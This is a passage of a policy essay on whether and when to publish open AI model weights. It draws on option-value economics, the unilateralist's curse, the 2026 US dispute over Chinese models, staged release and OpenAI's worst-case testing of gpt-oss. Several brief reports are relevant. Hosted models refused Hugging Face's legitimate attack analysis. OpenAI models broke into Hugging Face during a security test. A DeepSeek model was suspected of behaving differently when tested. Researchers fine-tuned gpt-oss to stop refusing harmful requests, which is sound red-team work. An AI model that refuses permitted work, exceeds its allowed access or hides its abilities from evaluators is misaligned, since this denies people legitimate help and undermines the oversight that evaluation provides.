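Locking the weights this way gives up much of what makes open weights useful. People who cannot read the weights cannot study or freely alter them, and they depend on the developer to keep issuing keys. Such a model is closer to a closed one that runs on the customer's premises. The protection also lasts only until somebody extracts the unlocked weights, and the customer has physical possession of the machine. After one extraction, copies would spread like those of any other model.

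Hardware locks could also work the other way round, with chips that refuse to run models without an approved signature. This would not affect chips people already own. Neither kind of lock has been shown to protect a model whose weights anyone can download and read.

### What a durable safeguard would change

If data filtering or removable modules worked in frontier models, publication would still be irreversible, but the released weights might lack the most dangerous capability, so releasing them would carry less risk.

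An attacker would then have to supply the knowledge the developer had left out. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make undoing it sufficiently burdensome. For biological weapons, the burden could be considerable, since the attacker would need the right texts, the computing power and enough expertise to tell whether the model had learned correctly. But only one person would need to succeed, because anyone who restored the knowledge could publish the modified model.

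The developer would still have to get the filter right before release. If it overlooked an important set of documents, it could correct the next model but not the one already published. For hacking, there may be no separate body of knowledge to leave out, because the dangerous skill is so close to ordinary programming.

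## Deciding now or waiting when a release cannot be reversed

A developer that cannot correct a model after publishing it can still choose when to publish. In the 1970s, economists thinking about land and forests worked out the value of delaying a permanent decision whose consequences are uncertain. Their reasoning also applies, with few changes, to releasing model weights.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that its owner can develop now, develop later or preserve. Development is permanent, and the owner doesn't yet know how the benefits of developing and preserving will compare. If better information arrives later, the owner can act on it only if the land is still undeveloped.

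Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" used this shortcut.

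Arrow and Fisher called the amount that the shortcut leaves out quasi-option value, and many economists now call it option value. It is how much more a delay is worth if the decision-maker can use the new information to choose in the second period than if they have to fix that choice today.

Option value = E[max(act, refrain)] − max(E[act], E[refrain])

E is the average over all possible outcomes, and "act" and "refrain" are the second-period values of the two choices. Option value is never negative, because a person who receives information can ignore it.

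A positive option value strengthens the case for waiting, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that immediate development can still be the best choice if it brings enough benefit. They quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

### A release over two periods

Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if people can use it. With probability p it is dangerous and also does 40 of harm in each period. At the end of the first period the developer finds out whether the model is dangerous, even if nobody else has used it.

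| Choice | Expected value | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 − 80p | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| Release now in a form the developer can withdraw | 20 − 50p | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 10 − 10p | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Publishing the weights brings a benefit of 20 over the two periods and, if the model is dangerous, a harm of 80. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model suffers a harm of 40 in the first period and loses the benefit of 10 in the second, for a total loss of 50. A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period and, if the model is safe, 10 in the second.

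Publishing the weights beats waiting only when p is below 1/7, or about 14%. If the developer could withdraw the model later, releasing it at once would beat waiting for any p below 1/4. Between these two thresholds, irreversibility alone makes waiting the better choice, since the benefits, the harm and the odds are the same in both cases. At p = 0.2, for example, waiting is worth twice as much as publishing, but a developer that could withdraw the model should release it at once.

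A developer could easily make Henry's mistake here by ignoring what it was about to learn and assuming it would publish in the second period regardless. At p = 0.2, it would value waiting at 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than the 4 from publishing now, so it would publish now. The correct value of waiting is 8, and the difference of 6 is the option value.

The result depends on how long the weights stay in use. If they are used for ten periods instead of two, and the danger still becomes clear after the first, publishing beats waiting only if p is below 1/31, or about 3%. The threshold for a release that can be withdrawn is still 1/4. Waiting one period loses the same benefit as before, but a dangerous model can now do harm for nine more periods after the first.

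Waiting also causes permanent losses. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. In the example, this loss is the 10 that nobody receives in the first period. But a developer can end a delay at any time, unlike the harm from published weights. The example assumes that the capability stays private while the developer waits, which is false if a rival publishes an equivalent model.

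### When only use reveals the danger

The developer has no reason to wait if it can learn about the danger only by releasing the model, because it would begin the second period knowing no more than it did at the start. At p = 0.2, waiting is worth 2 and publishing now is worth 4. The developer should publish immediately if p is below 1/4 and never publish if it is above.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish "independent learning", which doesn't require development, from "dependent learning", which does. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site off the California coast contains enough oil. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think that learning about environmental damage, like studying the plants, usually doesn't require development.

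AI involves both kinds of learning. A developer can test in private whether a model can find software flaws, but is much less able to predict what millions of people will try to do with the model, or how schools and employers will change once everyone has it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies this distinction to AI. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a harm rises with the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. This favours faster adoption if society can later abandon the technology. In the two-period example, releasing a model that can be withdrawn is better than never releasing it as long as p is below 0.4. When p is between 0.25 and 0.4, the release loses on average in the first period, but the developer learns something it can use in the second.

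Gans's results are more mixed when adoption is irreversible. A planner who expects the technology to do more good than harm should start on a smaller scale than if there were nothing to learn. A mildly pessimistic planner may also want to start on a small scale, just to learn about its effects.

Weights are hard to release to only a few people, as the LLaMA leak showed, but a developer can first host the model for a limited group and keep the weights private.

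Suppose the developer hosts the model for a fraction x of the potential users, notices a danger, if there is one, with probability x, and publishes in the second period if it notices nothing. At p = 0.2 this plan is worth 2 + 8x. The developer would get 2 by waiting and then publishing without learning anything. Hosting adds 2x in net benefits during the first period and 6x by preventing some dangerous publications. The plan is better than publishing now when x is above one quarter, even though the developer can learn about dangers only through use.

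In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) use "testing value" to mean the extra value of information gained by developing part of a resource. They find that testing value often favours partial development, whereas waiting for outside information leads to all-or-nothing choices.

The calculation somewhat overstates the value of hosting the model first. People who can't send their data to a host gain nothing from that stage. Hosting also reveals little about what people will do once they can remove the model's safeguards. The developer has to investigate that by testing altered versions itself.

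### What tests before release can find

Imperfect tests can make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the tests detect a dangerous model with probability q, and the developer publishes if they find nothing. At p = 0.2, waiting is then worth 2 + 6q, which is better than publishing now if the tests detect more than a third of dangerous models.

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because another prompt, a better tool or extra training might have succeeded. Testing a version that doesn't refuse requests removes one reason for underestimating the model's abilities. It is harder to correct for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently, as Concordia AI suspected a DeepSeek model of doing.

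Even an accurate test measures only what people can do with the model today. The weights stay the same, but the methods and software for using them improve. People can later connect the model to programs that search the web or run code, have it make many attempts at a problem, or fine-tune it on examples written by a stronger model.

Testers can anticipate some of the dangers a model might later pose by fine-tuning it and giving it the best tools available, but they cannot use methods that nobody has invented. If such a method later makes an old model dangerous, the developer can switch the model off only if the weights were never published.

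Another month of testing would not reveal dangers of this kind, so they are a reason for caution about publishing but not for a short delay. If they made up more than two-thirds of the total danger in the example, q would be below one third and publishing now would be better than waiting. If they also raised p well above 1/4, the developer would do best to keep the weights private indefinitely.

Gans also argues that laboratory tests can find only the direct effects of a technology. In a school, for instance, AI might make it harder to assess students and so weaken their motivation, but over several years it might also give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial could pick up the harm and miss the benefit. Tests can therefore hold back a harmless model as well as clear a dangerous one.

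### Adopting a technology whose harms may be permanent

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the argument to a whole economy over several decades. Each sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

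The conclusion depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that the harm grows in proportion to the technology's power. The second is that, in the main case, the harm in each sector is at least as large as what the technology produces there. The third is that people become more confident as time passes without a disaster, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

A planner who cares about average outcomes should let a sector switch when its immediate gain is greater than its expected loss:

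gain now > μ × λ × η × later loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The later loss includes the lasting damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

The best path is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors with the least potential for harm and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average of 20 years before it would strike, and even odds that a sector could switch back. They assume a disaster would do harm worth one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old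 one by 2%.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress is a reason for slower adoption here because it makes a disaster more damaging and puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses less of it. This result depends on the harm being large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster progress is a reason for faster adoption.

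The model covers the use of a technology, not the publication of weights, but it helps show what publication changes. In the model, every sector that can go back to the old technology after a disaster does so. A bank that found its AI system harmful would probably stop using it, but a criminal would not. η is therefore close to 1 for deliberate misuse of published weights, even if ordinary businesses could switch back easily.

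Publishing a model's weights also weakens one of the policies that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Under their "regulatory sandbox", the government bans the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe elsewhere. A government can enforce this ban against hospitals and power companies, but not against an anonymous person with a copy of the weights.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their parameters are hugely uncertain and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. Gans challenges their assumption that learning comes with time alone. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, but add that it might also increase the risk.

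### When any one of several developers can publish

Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which would remain even if every developer cared only about the common good. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides for the rest.

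Suppose ten developers have similar models that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. In general, if each of N developers has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

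One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them, but in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse is milder for actions that people can undo, because others can correct the mistake with some effort or expense.

The 65% figure depends on the developers making independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same tests and research, they would tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance would be only 10%. The real figure for a group of AI companies probably lies between the two, before allowing for their commercial reasons to publish.

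Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for the developers to share and discuss their evidence. They may still disagree, and sharing may be unwise if the evidence itself explains how to do harm.

Alternatively, each developer can allow for the curse on its own. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their first estimate. Similarly, a developer can estimate how good a release would be if every other developer had decided against it. In one version of the paper's model, the true value of the action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should then act if its estimate is above 0, a member of a pair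 only if its estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

The remaining approach is to defer to the group's decision, even without agreeing with it, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote or imagining how such a vote would go. Voting works very well in theory. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that six or more are wrong is less than one in 6,000. Laws work less well across borders, because the country that has the most favorable view of a release can permit it. Bostrom and colleagues also cite as a precedent the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which lasted until a conference the next year settled on safety guidelines.

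Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their case for conformity, which is that many people who acted alone against the views of their peers now seem to have been right. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a serious weakness in the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have held earlier dissenters back too much, in which case the curse would have been a useful counterweight. Neither reply shows that AI developers currently publish too readily. Ellsberg's leak was also as irreversible as any release of weights, so irreversibility alone cannot distinguish good unilateral decisions from bad ones.

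*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the problem largely disappears if people take their own fallibility into account. This fits the auction remedy, but a developer would need to know roughly how many others have a similar model and how reliable their judgement is. It would also have to act on that estimate even when publishing might bring it customers.

A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If only companies with a sufficiently capable model can vote, the vote excludes companies that chose not to build one because they thought it was a bad idea, along with everyone else the release would affect. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite error, blocking releases that should go ahead. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

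## How supporters and critics of open release both use irreversibility

Almost everyone who argues about open weights agrees that publication is permanent. Some conclude that developers should settle their doubts before publishing. Others answer that permanence is one of the main attractions of open weights, or that keeping models closed can also cause losses that are hard to reverse.

### The case for caution

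The cautious argument has four premises:

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, repair other people's copies or see how they use them.
2. Some dangers of a capable model may come to light only after publication.
3. A developer that keeps the weights private can still respond to such a danger, and can still publish later.
4. For some models, the possible harm outweighs what people lose by waiting.

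The conclusion is that, before release, the developer of such a model has to show that publishing it is safe enough, and critics don't have to show that it is dangerous.

The first three premises imply that waiting has option value, but not that this value outweighs the drawbacks of waiting, which is the fourth premise. The argument doesn't specify how much proof a developer owes or who should judge it, so people who accept it have supported quite different policies.

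The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses irreversibility mainly as a reason to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the release of a model with dangerous capabilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The paper treats the months before an open-weight model matches a closed one as time for defenders to strengthen their systems, and it doesn't ask developers to keep such models private.

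Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that, because publication has no "undo" function, a developer that plans to publish a model should assess its risks more thoroughly than one that plans to host it, and should let testers fine-tune it for misuse before release. They expect some future models to be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", though better defences could later make them safe to release. They doubt that every developer will take these precautions voluntarily, so they suggest that governments consider liability law, licences and fines. They point out that only regulation can enforce a rule before release; a court can make a developer pay for harm afterwards but cannot recover the copies.

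Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, propose tiers of access. Most models could stay open. Models above a set danger threshold would be available only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists, or in a "sandbox" where people can work with the model but cannot copy its weights. They accept that some models may become too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is stricter and rules out open weights for every model in its top tier.

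Some publishers of open weights accept part of the argument too. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, recommend that open-weight developers trigger alarms at lower capability levels than closed developers do, because after release open-weight developers will have no controls left to compensate for a mistake.

Supporters and critics of open release disagree about how likely severe harm is, how well tests can detect it, and how far to trust companies and governments with the decision. More proof that released weights are permanent would not help anyone choose among these policies, because it would not resolve those disagreements.

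### Permanence as a benefit

Users gain some security when a developer can no longer change or withdraw a model. AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights, which give people "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate".

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had directed the company to deny foreign nationals access to them, according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the resulting export controls forced the models offline for nearly three weeks, after Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how serious a security flaw was. A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

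The US government wants similar protection for itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security tells agencies to make sure no vendor can disable or materially alter the systems their missions depend on.

A host can also refuse a particular job. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

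Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often hosts block legitimate work of this kind. The incident also doesn't prove that solving the problem requires publishing weights. A host could approve emergency access for known responders, or a developer could give them a private copy.

Private copies could also give other customers some of the permanence they want. A hospital, for example, could sign a contract to run its own copy of a model, which the vendor would have no right to change. But a large hospital can negotiate such a contract more easily than a small clinic can, and a government can forbid the vendor to honour it.

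Public weights do not fully guarantee access either, because the user still needs machines to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. Most organisations would have to rent these, and the owner could refuse to rent to them. Permanence is therefore most useful for models small enough to run on the user's own hardware, which are usually also the models whose permanence is least worrying.

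### Whether withholding can do permanent harm

Another reply to the cautious argument is that it counts irreversible losses on only one side. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 companies eventually signed, says that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and leaves "critical technology in the hands of a few providers".

Commey's model makes room for such losses. It values a release policy as follows:

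W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit people get from the model at each moment and H is the harm. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years. I is a one-time, unrecoverable loss. Commey's main case sets I above zero for open weights and at zero for hosted models, but other runs give hosted models an irreversible loss too. That loss could arise if an attacker broke into the provider, a political faction captured it, or many services that relied on it failed together.

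Commey's model compares four policies: hosting only, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no restrictions. Each policy comes out best under some plausible-looking set of numbers. Commey doesn't claim to know which numbers are right, so the model can't settle the dispute. It does show that counting an irreversible loss for only one policy biases the comparison.

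If closed models do concentrate power, publishing weights is only a partial remedy. Seger and colleagues find that it spreads the ability to adapt existing models more than the ability to build the next frontier model, which takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and skilled labour. The original developer can also copy outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire the people who made them. Publishing weights does least to spread power over how society governs AI, for which Seger and colleagues suggest other measures, such as citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards and ordinary regulation.

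Concentration is also usually easier to reverse than publication. A market takes years to concentrate, and even then a government can break up companies, new firms can enter, and a developer that withheld a model can publish it. These remedies become harder as customers, skills and technical standards settle around the leading firms. Collingridge described this slow process using the example of the car. It is a serious problem, but people can undo much of it if they are willing to make the effort.

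The exception is a company or government that becomes powerful enough to block the remedies. In a statement on Anthropic's website, chief executive Dario Amodei says one of his primary concerns is that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain "permanent military superiority" or to deeply repress its own people. He thinks open weights have nothing to do with that danger, because the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret. A supporter of open weights could answer that this is a reason to make sure nobody else depends on a few providers. Both sides worry about an irreversible loss of power, but they disagree about whether publishing weights would prevent it.

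The signatories of the letter also warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that nobody can recall an open-weight model but thinks an American ban would make the world less safe. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. If American companies stopped releasing such models, Hedlin argues, people elsewhere would download Chinese models that might be more dangerous, and the United States would lose its best way of spreading new safeguards. It would also have less leverage in negotiating safety standards, since it could not offer to restrict comparable models of its own.

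Hedlin's remedy suggests this loss is reversible. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met performance and safety standards, and pay only on delivery. That is expensive, but no amount of money could recall published weights. Some damage would remain, because any unsafe models people had downloaded in the meantime would stay in circulation.

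It is also mainly a loss to the United States. A clinic in another country that uses a Chinese model instead of an American one loses little, unless the Chinese model is less safe or China stops publishing new ones. Uren wrote in July 2026 that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on open-weight models.

### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments moved from policy papers into national politics when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. One independent index ranked it third among all models, and it cost much less to use than its American rivals.

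Parts of the US government had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models since the year before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have largely cut off American access to their models. Officials had also discussed a public warning, supply-chain rules, and an order making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about harming innovation had blocked all of these plans, but Kimi K3 revived them.

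In the week after the announcement, officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The accusation was about copying, so it would apply equally to a Chinese company that kept its weights private.

The open letter appeared on July 24. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Willison (2026) reported 235 by August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had not signed.

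Amodei replied on July 27, the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

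The two texts agree on more than the public dispute suggested. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. Both texts reject a ban, say that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and argue that unlawful copying should be met with targeted legal and commercial measures.

Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. The letter's wording is milder than the claims he disputes. Its signatories write that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models, and that defenders need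 models comparable to those of attackers.

The larger difference is timing. The signatories favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test for dangers before release. If a harm counts as demonstrated only once it has happened, the signatories' protections would start after the developer can no longer withdraw the model. If a convincing laboratory test also counts, the two positions are close. The signatories don't say in the letter which they mean.

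In his statement, Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails testing. If failure blocked publication, the rule would ban some open releases, though not open weights as a category. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making market access depend on passing. This would put pressure on companies that want American customers, but it would not stop individuals from downloading a model published abroad. Amodei recognises that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks that may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too.

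All the parties had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out the machines, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies but denied that this was his aim. Google and OpenAI also earn money from closed models, yet both signed, so commercial interest doesn't reliably predict which side a company took. Commey expects it to distort decisions in both directions: a company that profits from controlling access may withhold too much, and one that profits from wide adoption may publish too much, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

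By early August, neither side had got everything it wanted. The White House adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that it does not restrict open models once they are released. The government had not decided its policy on Chinese models.

### Keeping the choice open for longer

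A developer can widen access in stages and delay the irreversible step, rather than publishing at once or never. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the largest version 264 days after announcing the model.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, proposes a more elaborate version. The company, which published two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small in the summer of 2026, advises developers to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A developer might first let a small group use the model through an API. Selected defenders could then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone decided whether to publish the weights.

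Each stage is supposed to produce evidence or protection needed for the next. Defenders can find and repair weaknesses, researchers can measure what the model does without its safeguards, and monitoring public use can reveal unforeseen kinds of misuse. The developer can stop or go back as long as it controls the weights. Giving researchers copies of the weights would put that control at risk, as the LLaMA leak showed. Seger and colleagues suggest limiting copies to people whose work requires them and marking each copy with a unique fingerprint, which might identify a leaker but would not undo the leak.

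The company's own release was a fairly easy test of the plan. Its staff and four outside organisations tested Inkling, and the staff also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. They found no material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available, so the company did not have to decide what to do with a model that had a new and dangerous ability, the case where the staged approach would matter most. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has yet to work out what evidence should justify each step, what should stop the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. It also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in one of the middle stages.

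Stages also take time, and the time may not be long enough to help. Commey points out that early access gives selected defenders a real head start only if they finish their protections before the public release and before capable attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. If both happen at constant average rates, the probability of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the early-access period lasts τ years. The period succeeds if defenders finish before it ends and before attackers find a substitute. Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95 a year, so attackers need a little over a year on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2). A two-week period, about what Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3, then succeeds 7% of the time, and a six-month period 52%. Even an unlimited period succeeds only 68% of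 the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Both rates are guesses, but a head start of days is too short for defenders who need months.

### The facts in dispute

Commey lists six quantities that a release decision needs but nobody has measured. Most of the questions below come from that list, and the rest come from the arguments about late dangers and concentrated power.

- How many serious dangers can tests find before release, and how many come to light only afterwards?
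- Whom does withholding a model delay? Well-funded attackers might steal a model, distil one or use a foreign release, while small defenders wait. With Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of such attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year.
- How many people would do serious harm with a free download but have no other way to get the capability? Withholding is most effective against this group.
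- How long do defenders need to turn access into working protection, and does wider access produce more protection than attacks?
- How often do hosts or governments cut off legitimate users, and could private copies or emergency access solve the problem without publication?
- How much would open weights reduce the power of the leading companies, and how hard would it be to reverse that concentration later by other means?

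## Judging a release by what is already public

Several of these disputes depend on how much a release adds to what people can already do. Anyone can download thousands of models, use closed ones through an app, or search the web. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what these alternatives already pose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk, and its definition allows for releases that lower a risk.

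Marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of models already public, is an attractive measure for an irreversible decision. If an equivalent model is already public, the developer gives up little control by releasing another. But every release adds to the stock of public models and none can be withdrawn, so a standard based on that stock can only become looser.

### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

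Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
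4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps often make an alarming finding less serious. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts, and a spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. The analyst can also compare an open release with a closed one, but then has to ask how well the host's safeguards work in practice.

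Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. By themselves, these studies cannot show that open models have made society less safe, though their findings may still be correct. Part of the reason researchers disagreed so sharply is that they had examined different steps under different assumptions.

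In two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, but low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. But users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run the result on a laptop or phone. In the case of software flaws, attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones.

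The second verdict was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two and a half years later, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at this task than planned. An estimate of marginal risk can quickly go out of date, and a release based on it cannot be undone.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete basis for a release decision. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

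### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI carried out one of the most detailed public comparisons of a new model with existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

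OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers both absolute and marginal risk. For absolute risk, it considers whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For marginal risk, it considers whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

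The researchers simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including finding errors that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

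They compared this altered model with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
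| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Hacking | Equal or worse | Not compared |

The hacking training barely helped. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and other ways of improving the altered model's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

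OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. The company also found that, on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, but they judged the marginal risk small and said the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

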